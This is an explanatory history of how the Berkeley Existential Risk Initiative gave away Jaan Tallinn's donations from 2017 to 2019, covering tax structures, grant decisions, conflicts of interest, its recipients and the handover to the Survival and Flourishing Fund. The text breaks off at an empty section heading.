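# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grantmaking for Jaan Tallinn, 2017–2019

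## What was BERI, and how did it come to give away Jaan Tallinn's money?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small American charity that helps researchers who work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. It mainly supplies other groups with staff, purchasing, administration or money. From 2017 to 2019, its Organizational Grants Program also gave other charities money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded the internet-telephone company Skype. BERI handed this work over in 2019, and a grant of about $2 million from the program started the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Tallinn still gives.

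Andrew Critch, a mathematician, set up BERI in February 2017. He had worked as an algorithmic trader and then as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He had also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which developed within MIRI. BERI later gave grants to both organisations. In 2017 Critch was a full-time AI safety researcher and ran the new charity unpaid, on the side.

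### Help that universities are slow to give

The fullest account of the early BERI is its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. In it, BERI offered researchers "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support". It expected to work mainly with universities, and for the time being only with people in AI safety, because its leaders knew that field.

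For example, BERI did two small jobs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. When university staff could not come in to set up CHAI's first conference, which was held at short notice and outside working hours, BERI hired an event coordinator to do it. BERI also lent CHAI a contract web developer to work on its website, which a student, Smitha Milli, had built and maintained herself. The developer usually made changes on the day someone asked for them, and Milli reported that she could give more attention to her research. These accounts come from testimonials BERI collected for a funding request, so they are better evidence of the kind of work it did than of how much the work was worth.

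Researchers who already knew what they needed sent requests to BERI. Critch, with advice from others, then judged how much the task would matter and whether somebody else would do it anyway. BERI typically gave new contractors a two-month trial on small projects before trusting them with larger ones. It argued that a small charity with few restrictions on its spending could do all of this faster than a university.

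Grantmaking was barely part of the plan. The proposal lists grants for visiting researchers and funding for workshops and courses as possible uses of extra money, along with office snacks and ergonomic desks. BERI wanted to fill nine roles, including a machine learning engineer, an illustrator and a typesetter for scientific papers, but none involved assessing other charities.

BERI was still a small organisation, with a volunteer director who wanted to spend at most one day a week on it, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. It had about $50,000 available, made up of about $30,000 in hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan that it had to repay within the year. It told Open Philanthropy that it had no robust track record.

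The earliest recorded grant to BERI came on 21 March 2017 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations for work on humanity's long-run prospects. According to the fund's payout note, *March 2017* (2017), Critch had asked for $50,000. The fund gave $14,838.02, all it had at the time, and two other sources made up the rest. The fund's manager knew Critch, believed he could "make this happen", and thought a year or two would show whether the service was useful. He also wrote that he had done little to check whether someone else would have funded it.

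Open Philanthropy followed in July 2017 with a grant of $403,890. This was exactly the total of two lines in BERI's budget, $162,490 for core operations over a year and a half and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. BERI had also asked for a possible $245,810 to expand further, which this grant did not cover. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) that it made the grant because academic institutions often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. It thought BERI could plausibly help other universities in the same way later.

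The money let BERI grow a little. Kyle Scott, who had helped to run the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre on existential risk, left to join BERI. FHI announced his move in its update for the third quarter (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). In October BERI advertised in the EA Newsletter (2017) for an engineer, a project manager and an operations assistant. By then it had also started giving away money.

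### Tallinn as a donor

Tallinn was one of the first engineers at Skype, and before that at the file-sharing service Kazaa. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile in Popular Science's Winter 2018 issue, reports that he sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. He later invested in young technology companies, including the AI laboratory DeepMind, where he was also a director, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Tallinn told Kahn (2020) that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. Kahn's article, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, also cites another publication's 2019 estimate that his fortune was $900 million.

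Accounts differ on how Tallinn came to worry about AI. Kahn traces it to the DeepMind investment. Tallinn has credited the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at MIRI, especially the argument that an AI able to improve itself might quickly get beyond anyone's control. Popular Science supports Tallinn's version, reporting that he found one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, spent most of a year reading the rest, and then wrote to offer help. They talked for four hours in a bakery café near San Francisco. Afterwards Tallinn gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

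Tallinn went on to make larger gifts directly. In the winter of 2010–11 he and another donor matched other people's contributions to MIRI dollar for dollar, up to a total of $125,000. He explained at the time that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously. In 2012 he put close to $200,000 into founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In the fundraising year that began in March 2013 he gave MIRI $100,000, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014). That was about 6 per cent of what MIRI raised that year, and well below the gifts of two other technology investors. By the time of the Popular Science profile he had given more than $310,000 to FHI and more than $600,000 to MIRI. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Massachusetts charity concerned with dangerous technologies.

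Tallinn described his approach to giving in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), an interview from Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to do the most good with their money or careers. He said that he gave seed funding to capable people who shared his aims, and gave more if they stayed and produced work. Over about ten years, he had spread his money across ten to twenty organisations and projects.

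In 2017 Tallinn decided to give much more. He said, half joking, that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make his fortune worthless, so he had to work out how long he had left to spend it. Giving more meant that someone had to find more recipients, check them, and send the money, and Tallinn had been doing this as an individual.

### Three routes for a large donor

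A donor in that position can go on giving directly, build a foundation, or work through a charity that already exists.

Direct giving is simple and leaves every decision with the donor, but the donor also has to do the work, and it can create work for the recipient. Kahn describes a gift from January 2018, when Tallinn gave 350 ether, a cryptocurrency, to Faculty AI, a London company, for safety research. The ether was then worth about $434,000. He gave ether because selling it first would have brought a tax bill and left less to give. Faculty's accountants had to find someone who knew how to account for cryptocurrency, which few small research groups would want to do for each gift.

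A donor can solve this by setting up a foundation with its own staff. The donor can choose its board and programme officers, and the foundation can build up expertise over decades. But someone has to recruit those people and run the foundation, and American law treats a charity funded by one person more strictly than other charities. It generally requires such a private foundation to pay out a minimum amount each year, and it limits the foundation's dealings with its donor.

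The third route depends on the legal distinction between private foundations and public charities, the two kinds of charity that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. A public charity draws broad support from the public or qualifies on some other ground, as a university does. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, classes BERI as a public charity. BERI could therefore accept a large donation and pass it on as grants, using its existing bank account, bookkeeping and staff.

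Under the common test for public support, at least a third of a charity's income over five years must come from the public, and any one individual's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of the total. If a charity receives $500,000 from many small donors and $5 million from one rich donor over that period, only $110,000 of the rich donor's money counts. Its public support is then $610,000, or about 11 per cent of its income, so the rich donor's gifts can endanger the public charity status that made the charity useful to him.

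At Effective Altruism Global in 2018, Tallinn was asked where other donors should put their money. He said that he could not easily give BERI more because his share of its funding would become too large, and that it might help if others joined him. He did not name the public-support test, but it is the most likely explanation. By then, BERI had added a second legal entity, the BERI Support Fund.

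This third route includes two other arrangements. A donor can make a restricted gift, which the recipient may spend only on a stated purpose. If someone gives BERI money solely for grants to other charities, BERI cannot use it to hire event coordinators. With an unrestricted gift, the charity decides how to spend the money.

The other arrangement is a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the assets in it. The donor, or someone the donor names, recommends grants, and the sponsor usually makes them after checking that the recipient is eligible. Part of Critch's first $50,000 came from a personal DAF, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund now has one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The sponsor handles the legal work and the payments, but it does not normally know which researchers in a small field are good, so a donor who wants that judgement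 has to find it elsewhere.

### From helping researchers to helping a donor

Tallinn recalled in the 2018 interview that he approached BERI because it existed to help institutions that work on existential risk, and he thought it might help him too. He described the aim as finding out how to "institutionalize" him. Critch, who was in the room, had joked the day before that Tallinn qualified for BERI's services because he was like an institution.

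That explains why Tallinn wanted an intermediary, but neither he nor Critch seems to have said publicly why he chose BERI over a foundation of his own or a donor-advised fund. Judging from the circumstances, Critch is a plausible reason. He had worked at MIRI, which Tallinn had funded for years, and he knew the small circle of people who were likely to apply. BERI also promoted itself to universities on quick decisions and few restrictions on spending, which would also have suited a donor who thought time was short. Experience cannot have been the reason, since BERI was a few months old and had never run a grants programme.

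Tallinn could still give directly while using BERI. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026, shows $1,631,447 from Tallinn and, separately, $1,101,000 from BERI. The first figure is about $1 million more than the total Popular Science reported in its Winter 2018 issue. The list includes matching funds that a donor's gift brought in, so the difference does not exactly measure his later direct gifts, but it would be hard to explain if he had made none.

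BERI announced its grants programme on 25 September 2017, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on Timelines Wiki, compiled from BERI's own posts. It announced the first two grants at the same time, $100,000 each to MIRI and FLI. Together they came to about half of what Open Philanthropy had given BERI for a year and a half of work. Three weeks later, in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI thanked "the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Jaan Tallinn" for its $100,000. Tallinn's part in the programme was therefore public before December, when he gave BERI about $5 million, some twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant.

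## How did the money pass through BERI, and who decided on grants?

Tallinn gave money to BERI, which held it in its own accounts and then paid it out as grants to other charities. Once he had made a gift, the money belonged to BERI, and BERI's directors were legally responsible for how they used it. He could attach a condition to a gift, but he could no longer direct each payment.

Tallinn's gift of about $5 million in December 2017 went to the Organizational Grants Program. Timelines Wiki lists it separately from two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 that arrived the same month, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation. That suggests he restricted it to grants, though neither he nor BERI seems to have published its terms.

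### BERI's first year of accounts

US charities of BERI's size report their income, spending, officers and grants each year in a public return called Form 990. According to Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, BERI's first one listed 2017 revenue of $8,278,780, expenses of $668,662 and year-end net assets of $7,610,118.

Tallinn's December gift was therefore about 60 per cent of the year's revenue. The two $100,000 gifts, Open Philanthropy's $403,890 and the first $50,000 that Critch raised bring the identified total to about $5.65 million, leaving roughly $2.6 million without a known source. Tallinn may have given some of that too. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry lists more than $7 million in gifts from him to BERI by July 2022, but does not divide them by year. BERI may never have published a complete breakdown, because it names donors only with their permission and combines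 the others' gifts, according to its *Transparency* page.

It is also unclear who paid for the grants BERI made before December, of which there were four between September and November, worth $270,000 in all. Tallinn evidently paid for the $100,000 to MIRI, since MIRI thanked him for it along with BERI. He probably paid for the other three as well, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes his donations as the source of the program's money, and BERI had no other obvious way to afford the grants. It had only about $50,000 in the middle of the year, and Open Philanthropy's money was for BERI's core staff and their work with CHAI. If Tallinn paid for all four, he had already given or promised BERI at least $270,000 before the large gift, which would explain a little of the missing revenue.

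BERI had planned to lend engineers and event coordinators to researchers, but grants quickly became most of what it spent. With two more in December, the grants recorded for 2017 come to $470,000, about 70 per cent of the year's expenses if BERI booked them all in that year.

Most of the money, though, was still in BERI's accounts at the end of the year. BERI spent $3,839,522 in 2018 against revenue of $1,668,068, and $3,505,219 in 2019 against revenue of $860,570. Its net assets fell to about $2.9 million over those two years. BERI was holding several million dollars, much of it presumably Tallinn's, while it decided where the money should go.

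### The BERI Support Fund

In January 2018, a month after the large gift, BERI formed a second charity, the BERI Support Fund. The Fund was a supporting organisation, meaning that it qualified as a public charity because it existed to support another public charity and was legally tied to it. American law recognises three types of supporting organisation. The Fund was a Type I, which has the closest tie, and the supported charity controls it much as a parent company controls a subsidiary. BERI could appoint most of the Fund's board.

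The Fund's 2018 return, which Siviq reproduces almost line by line, lists Critch as president, McKenzie Ashkie as treasurer and Raymond Arnold as secretary. None of them gave the Fund more than half an hour a week. It had no employees, and BERI did most of the administration. The Fund's income was almost entirely a single gift of property, valued at $1,532,801, which it sold at a loss of about $19,000. It spent $3,984, all on office expenses. It had begun to investigate some grants but had not concluded any.

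The public copy of the return leaves out the donor's name. Tallinn is the obvious candidate, because he gave cryptocurrency to another organisation that January and the Fund reported that it had raised funds in Europe. But the Fund also ticked a box for a gift from a related organisation, without giving an amount, and the related organisation it named was BERI. The ticked box may refer to the property, in which case BERI gave the Fund something it already owned, or only to the $300 that the Fund received in other contributions.

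The Fund became active the next year, when it spent about $1.1 million. By the end of 2021 it had no assets left.

### Oversight or tax?

The only recorded reason for creating the Fund is second-hand. Timelines Wiki reports that the Fund created more oversight of grantmaking, and the wiki's compiler, Issa Rice, added "how?" in brackets.

The Fund had some safeguards. Its stated purpose limited it to supporting organisations its donors did not control, and it kept minutes of its board meetings. However, Critch ran both organisations, BERI could choose most of the Fund's directors, and Ashkie had earned $13,079 from BERI that year. Arnold was the only director who reported no working hours at BERI. The return lists all three as independent, but a board with this much overlap could not have added much outside scrutiny.

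Tax law is a better explanation, but this is an inference, since BERI does not seem to have given it as a reason. The Fund's tax return lists BERI under category 7, which covers charities that rely on support from the general public or government. BERI therefore had to meet the public-support test, with its one-third threshold and 2 per cent cap on each donor.

For 2017 alone, 2 per cent of $8,278,780 is about $165,600. Only that much of Tallinn's $5 million would count as public support, while the total would include all of it. If every other dollar came from the public, public support would be about 42 per cent of the total, and BERI could still pass. But if the unexplained $2.6 million was also Tallinn's, the figure would be 10 per cent at most.

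The actual test is easier to pass. It covers five years, so one large gift matters less if other donors follow. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also treats a new charity as publicly supported for its first five years, whatever it receives, if the charity could reasonably expect to pass the test when it applied. BERI's revenue from 2017 to 2021 was about $15.6 million. If all of it counted as support, the limit for one donor over those years would be about $311,000.

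BERI was therefore in no immediate danger of losing its status in 2018. Further gifts on the same scale would have put that status at risk, because each would have added millions to the total but very little to the public part.

A supporting organisation does not have to pass this test, because its status comes from its tie to another charity. One donor can provide all of its money as long as he does not control the organisation. The Support Fund could not help with the $5 million that BERI had already accepted, but it could receive the next gift. This fits Tallinn's remark in 2018 that he could not easily give BERI more. If the Fund's property came from him, it also fits the accounts, which show that BERI's revenue fell by four-fifths in 2018 while the Fund took in $1.5 million.

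### Who chose the grantees

When BERI was mainly lending out contractors, Critch vetted every task himself and consulted advisers. BERI does not seem to have published an equivalent rule for grants to organisations. Critch was central to the grants Tallinn funded, and BERI's board had final legal responsibility. It is not clear how often the board voted on a grant or turned one down.

It is also unclear to what extent Tallinn suggested recipients. The first two grants went to MIRI, which he had supported for years, and to FLI, which he had co-founded. He already knew both organizations and could have given them the money directly, though BERI may still have judged them on their merits.

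A later case provides better evidence of BERI's own investigation. In *Seeking information on three potential grantee organizations*, a post on the EA Forum, Critch asked for testimonials from people with direct experience of three groups, which he called IPR, Leverage and Paradigm. He also asked readers to share the testimonial form with others. This was a sensible way to reach beyond his own acquaintances, and unusually open, since grantmakers seldom announce whom they are considering. BERI still had to decide how much weight to give each answer, and people with strong feelings about an organisation are the most likely to fill in such a form.

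BERI was much more explicit about how it would choose grants to individuals. In 2018 it invited anyone in the world to apply for its first "Project Grants", with a budget of $750,000. An anonymous committee of at least three people would rank the applications and fund the best until the money ran out. Each member needed at least a year's experience of leadership, management or research at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival. BERI would also assign an investigator to each project to make sure the recipient met the terms of the grant.

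At least 21 per cent of the committee had to come from outside BERI. One outsider would be enough on a committee of three or four, so BERI's own people could outvote that person. But applicants for individual grants knew that several people would compare the proposals and that at least one of them would not work for BERI. BERI made no such promise about grants to organisations, though some of those were larger than the whole budget for individuals.

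### Critch's ties to the grantees

Critch had close connections with two of the main recipients, CFAR and MIRI. He co-founded CFAR, and writes on his homepage that he took leave from a postdoctoral post in September 2013 to build it up. He was also a research fellow at MIRI, in 2015 and 2016 according to his February 2017 résumé (Critch, 2017), or from 2015 to 2017 according to his homepage. By either account, he left MIRI less than two years before BERI gave it a grant.

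CFAR received about $1 million from BERI between December 2017 and March 2018. In April, Anna Salamon of CFAR joined BERI as a volunteer to manage a new project for people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were concerned about existential risk.

None of this was secret, and Critch was not paying himself. Siviq's *Andrew Critch*, which collects the tax returns that list him as an officer, shows no pay from BERI or the Support Fund. His connections were part of what made him useful to Tallinn. In such a small field, anyone who could judge MIRI's research had quite probably worked with the people doing it.

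BERI's bylaws include a conflict-of-interest policy, and the Support Fund also had one. The Support Fund's policy required directors, officers and key employees to sign a statement each year that they had read it and would comply, and to disclose any financial interests and family relationships that could cause a conflict. Those are the usual categories, but they do not cover a founder's attachment to an organisation he helped to build when he has no money at stake. The obvious remedy would be for Critch to leave decisions about CFAR and MIRI to others, but BERI does not seem to have said publicly whether he did.

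### "Deserving trust"

BERI's leaders thought about the problem of trust. On 19 October 2017, less than a month after announcing the grants program, BERI published a post about growth, ethics and responsiveness. According to Timelines Wiki, the part on ethics referred to two essays on "deserving trust" that Critch had written on his blog earlier that year.

The first essay bases its argument on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player may take box A alone or both A and B. Box B holds $1,000. A predictor studied the player the day before and put $1,000,000 in box A if it expected the player to take only A. Otherwise, it left A empty. Since the predictor has already filled the boxes, taking both seems to gain the player $1,000 whatever A contains. Yet players who reason this way find A empty and leave with $1,000, while those who take only A leave with $1,000,000.

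*Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* then considers a version with transparent boxes. Critch argues that even a player who can see the million should leave the $1,000 behind, because the predictor would not have offered the million to somebody who would take both. The predictor does not need to be very good. If he predicts perfectly one time in ten and guesses at random the rest of the time, being the sort of person who takes one box raises the expected contents of box A by $100,000, at a cost of $1,000.

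Critch thinks that a person who accepts someone's trust is in a similar position, because the other party has tried to predict how they will behave and offered them an opportunity based on that prediction. It therefore makes sense for the person to stay loyal after collecting the benefit, even if disloyalty wouldn't harm their reputation. Many philosophers would still take both boxes, arguing that nothing a player does now can change what is inside them, but they can accept the conclusion about loyalty for ordinary moral reasons.

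*Deserving Trust, II* turns this into a practical test. Critch asks whether the people who trusted him would have done so if they had imagined beforehand what he was about to do. He applies the test to institutions as well as friends, and wants his colleagues to help him meet it.

This is a demanding standard for someone spending another man's money, and it directly addresses the risk that an intermediary will quietly use a gift for ends the donor would reject. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes. Someone who helped to build CFAR could sincerely believe that it deserved a large grant, pass his own test, and still overrate it in a way that a stranger would notice. The test also depends on the views of whoever gave the trust. Tallinn may have been happy for Critch to fund people he knew well, but an applicant whom nobody at BERI knew had less reason to be happy with that arrangement.

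Outsiders who wanted to check had little information. BERI's *Transparency* page lists audited accounts for 2017 and for 2020 onwards. For 2019 it lists accounts that accountants reviewed but did not audit. It lists no accounts for 2018, when BERI's spending rose almost sixfold.

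## Which organisations and people received grants, and how much?

BERI and its grantees announced ten grants to other charities between September 2017 and the handover in 2019, worth $1,975,000 in total. About half of the money went to CFAR and two-fifths to MIRI. FLI received most of the rest, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, received $25,000. Timelines Wiki lists nine of the grants, up to spring 2018, and MIRI (2019) announced the tenth.

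| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Not stated | Timelines Wiki |
| September 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | Not stated | Timelines Wiki |
| October 2017 | FLI | $50,000 | Not stated | Timelines Wiki |
| November 2017 | AAAI | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society | Timelines Wiki |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Gift to its year-end fundraiser | Timelines Wiki |
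| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | Not stated | Timelines Wiki |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue | Timelines Wiki |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 | Timelines Wiki |
| February or March 2018 | AAAI | $5,000 | Symposium on ethics, safety and trustworthiness in intelligent agents | Timelines Wiki |
| April 2019 | MIRI | $600,000 | Not stated | MIRI |

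The total leaves out the roughly $2 million that started SFF, since SFF was meant to give that money away again.

The two FLI entries are probably separate grants. The $100,000 comes from BERI's post of 25 September announcing the program, and the $50,000 from its activity update for October. The $50,000 could conceivably be an instalment of the $100,000, but the record contains no evidence of this. If it were, FLI's grants would come to $100,000 and the total would fall to $1,925,000.

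AAAI received the two smallest grants, each towards a particular event. It was the only one of the four recipients with no obvious earlier connection to the people behind the program. Nearly 99 per cent of the announced money went to charities that Critch or Tallinn had co-founded, worked for or already supported.

### CFAR and LessWrong

CFAR, which ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making, received its first $100,000 in December 2017, the month of Tallinn's $5 million gift. A further $800,000 followed a month later, the largest announced grant to any charity before the handover. BERI called it general support, which a charity can normally spend as it likes, but also said it was giving the money for the purchase of a venue. BERI and CFAR therefore probably both expected the money to go towards a venue, without making that a binding condition.

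The third grant, of $100,000, was for LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009 and where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. A small team was rebuilding the site as LessWrong 2.0. CFAR received the grant on the project's behalf because the project had no charitable status of its own. Without this grant, CFAR's own share of the announced money is about 46 per cent.

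CFAR probably received more than these three grants. Impala, a website that profiles grantmakers, puts CFAR's total from BERI at $1.7 million. The announced grants come to $1 million, and BERI gave CFAR another $70,125 in 2022, which leaves about $630,000 unaccounted for. BERI may have given some of that after the handover.

### The four grants to MIRI

Four announced grants to MIRI account for all but $1,000 of the $1,101,000 on its list of contributors. Three came before the handover and one after.

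BERI's two grants to MIRI in 2017 totalled $200,000. That year Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, so BERI's grants were about a sixth of Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year. BERI seems to have given MIRI almost nothing in 2018, since the lifetime total leaves only $1,000 unaccounted for.

BERI's April 2019 grant to MIRI was much larger, at $600,000. MIRI received about $5.7 million in 2018 and spent about $3.7 million, according to the tax return on Siviq. If its income in 2019 was similar, BERI supplied about a tenth of it. At the 2018 rate of spending, the grant would have covered nearly two months of MIRI's expenses.

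MIRI announced this $600,000 grant from BERI together with $2,112,500 over two years from Open Philanthropy. MIRI explained that Open Philanthropy had set the size of its grant by averaging the votes of a small committee of its own staff and outside advisers. It did not explain how BERI arrived at $600,000 or name a purpose for the money. It described both organisations as already among its largest funders of the past few years.

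MIRI then expected another $600,000 from BERI in early 2020 and counted it when estimating its reserves for its 2019 fundraiser. BERI granted $300,000 instead, which MIRI (2020) reported that April without explaining the difference. MIRI could easily absorb the shortfall, because in the same post it announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy, which was to cover about 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. BERI's grant was enough for about two weeks of MIRI's spending.

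By then BERI had stopped making grants to charities for Tallinn. It still had money at the end of 2019, so its last grant to MIRI may have come from his earlier donations, but MIRI thanked only BERI for it.

### How much the announcements leave out

Intellispect, another website that compiles tax returns, lists 18 grants from BERI since 2018, totalling $5,923,837. That is about three times the announced total, but the two figures cover different things.

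Intellispect's count continues to 2022, when BERI gave $91,121 to two organisations. It presumably also includes BERI's $300,000 grant to MIRI in 2020 and the $2 million that started SFF. That $2 million was probably part of the $2.5 million that Impala lists from BERI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where SFF has its donor-advised fund.

Intellispect's count also leaves out some grants. Its figure for 2022 equals the amount on BERI's return for grants to American organisations. BERI reported a further $298,299 that year for foreign organisations and individuals, and $126,500 for individuals in the United States. If Intellispect treated earlier years in the same way, its count would omit grants to British universities or individual researchers. It would also omit charities that received $5,000 or less in a year, because the form does not require BERI to name them. The form requires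 only a yearly total for each recipient, so one of the 18 "grants" may combine several payments.

Subtracting the 2022 grants and MIRI's $300,000 leaves about $5.5 million. The announced grants of 2018 and 2019, excluding AAAI's $5,000, account for $1.5 million of that, and SFF's money accounts for another $2 million to $2.5 million. BERI therefore gave American organisations roughly $1.5 million to $2 million from 2018 to 2021 that does not appear among the announced grants. This probably includes CFAR's missing $630,000 or so.

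This calculation assumes that BERI itself paid all the grants announced in its name. If the BERI Support Fund, which spent about $1.1 million in 2019, paid some of them, BERI's unidentified grants were larger. Either way, BERI gave American charities roughly twice as much as the announcements show, even without SFF. CFAR received half of the announced money, but its share of the total could therefore be quite different.

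### Grants to individuals

Tallinn's donations also paid for grants to individuals. On 1 December 2017, BERI announced an experimental Computing Grants program to help with computing costs. It is unclear how many of these grants BERI made or how much they were worth.

BERI wanted its larger 2018 program, Project Grants, to fund people who could work with less supervision than a typical contractor, on projects such as a book or research paper. Some would use the money to cut back on an existing job and spend the time on existential risk, while others already had time to spare.

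Applicants needed a working knowledge of English and could commit to no more than 50 hours a week in total for BERI and any employers. Anyone who needed shorter hours at an existing job had to get the employer to agree in writing.

A person working full-time could receive up to $300,000 a year, of which at most $150,000 could be salary and the rest was for expenses. Both limits were reduced in proportion for part-time work, so someone working half-time could receive up to $150,000 a year, including at most $75,000 in salary. Recipients could ask BERI to keep part of the grant and pay the project's bills directly, so that this part would not count as their income.

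In the round's first phase, applicants submitted a form by 30 June 2018 and could ask one or two people to recommend them. In the second, due to start by the end of August, BERI would notify the top applicants and give them time to settle terms with their employers, including any on intellectual property. BERI would give up all its rights if the employer was a university or public charity, but other employers had to propose an arrangement that suited BERI. If a top applicant could not reach an agreement within four weeks, BERI could choose someone from its shortlist instead.

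BERI received 55 applications and made 18 awards, according to Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, a listing for grant-seekers. The awards ranged from $1,900 to $150,000 and totalled $799,465, slightly over budget. The subjects included AI policy, forecasts of technical progress and websites for making predictions about existential risk. Some money also went to community building, including "circling", a practice in which group members talk about what they are feeling and noticing in the moment.

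The three committee members considered applicants' past work, the likely impact and cost of each project, and what would happen if BERI did not fund it. They contacted references and consulted advisers. The review took about 77 hours of work, or an hour and 24 minutes per application. The committee sent its recommendations to a separate body, the First Grant Fund Committee, and to BERI's board for approval.

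These 18 people together received almost exactly the same amount as CFAR received in January 2018. One reason for the more demanding procedure for individuals is that, unlike charities, they have no board and no legal duty to use their money for charitable purposes. BERI therefore had to monitor them more closely. They had to finish their projects or write a report explaining what went wrong and what they had learned. If BERI thought that someone had not made a strong effort and had learned little of value, it could ask for the money back.

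A reader of the announcement on the EA Forum objected to this last rule. The reader argued that much of the benefit of such a grant is feeling secure enough to take on valuable work, which people would lose if they might have to repay the money after six or twelve months. BERI replied that it expected several projects to fail and was very unlikely to ask for repayment. It offered nervous recipients monthly or quarterly check-ins, or an agreement in advance about what would count as a strong effort. This reply addresses most of the objection, but only for recipients who knew they could ask.

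BERI finished administering its last grants to individuals in 2022, and gave the remaining money to another organisation for a similar program.

### Results

BERI does not seem to have published an evaluation of the grants it made with Tallinn's money. The annual reports on its *Transparency* page begin with 2020, after the handover. A few signs of what the grants did are available, but it is hard to tell from them how much would have happened without BERI.

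LessWrong 2.0 is the clearest example of a project that lasted. Its team later took the name Lightcone Infrastructure, and BERI gave CFAR $70,125 in 2022 for Lightcone's work. BERI funded the team again, which suggests that it was satisfied. But LessWrong had other donors, and $100,000 covers a small team of programmers for only a few months.

The evidence is weaker for MIRI. In 2019 it wrote that it expected the new grants from BERI and Open Philanthropy to play an important role in its decisions as it hired more researchers. But Open Philanthropy's grant was three and a half times the size of BERI's $600,000, and in the previous year MIRI had taken in about $2 million more than it spent, so it might well have hired the same people without BERI's grant. The money could still have been useful as a reserve, since researchers are more likely to join an organisation that can promise to pay them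 for several years.

The Project Grants should have produced better evidence, because each recipient had to either finish a defined piece of work or explain why they had not. But Grantable's summary reports only lessons about the application process, such as that the reference forms had been unclear. A list of the 18 projects, with a sentence on how each ended, would have helped donors judge whether an open competition found good people whom Critch and Tallinn did not already know.

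## Why did the grantmaking move to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and what changed?

By late August 2019, BERI had announced on its website that it would stop giving Tallinn's money to other charities. Milan Griffes copied the notice to the EA Forum on 27 August as *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (2019). BERI planned to pass the work to "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from itself. Critch would oversee the change and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding existential risk work through other grantmakers.

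The handover did not cover grants to individuals. BERI would still make these grants as part of its collaborations with research groups, but it had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like the one in 2018.

BERI's notice gave no reason for the move, and neither BERI nor Tallinn seems to have given one elsewhere. The public-support test probably played a part, but BERI could already take large gifts through the Support Fund, so tax alone does not explain the move. A more important reason may have been that BERI was founded to give researchers practical help, and grants to charities had come to dominate its work. This would fit with BERI keeping its grants to people working with university groups, which are a form of practical help in a way that grants to MIRI or CFAR are not.

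### SFF's first grants

Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support, and BERI's Organizational Grants Program gave it about $2 million to start. If BERI paid all of that in 2019, it was about 57 per cent of BERI's spending that year. SFF has its own donor-advised fund, but calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and evaluations for donors who then pay the grants themselves.

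SFF lists six grants from its fund in the third quarter of 2019, worth $880,000. The largest was $280,000 for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. Three others, which made up 57 per cent of the total, went to projects that BERI had supported: $260,000 for LessWrong, $130,000 for FLI and $110,000 for CFAR.

In the fourth quarter the fund made fourteen grants worth $920,000. Only 18 per cent of the money went to familiar recipients, with $150,000 for CFAR and $20,000 for AAAI's conference on AI, ethics and society. The other grants were more varied than BERI's announced grants, and included $160,000 for longevity research, $100,000 for a meditation project and $60,000 for an institute that promotes new cities with their own laws.

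MIRI was the only one of BERI's four announced recipients that got no grant of its own from SFF's fund in 2019, though it received $70,000 for AI Impacts, a research project. In the first half of 2020, MIRI received $280,000 from Tallinn, $20,000 from SFF's fund and $40,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. The $300,000 from Tallinn and SFF equals the amount by which BERI's last grant fell short of what MIRI had expected that year, though this may be a coincidence.

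The fund had recommended $1.8 million in grants by the end of 2019, nearly all of its starting money. By the end of 2020 the total was about $2.88 million, so someone must have added money to the fund, but SFF does not seem to have said who. The gap between the starting money and the grants could be larger, because SFF's homepage attributes another $218,000 grant to an unexplained "SAF", while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) attributes it to SFF.

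### How the S-process works

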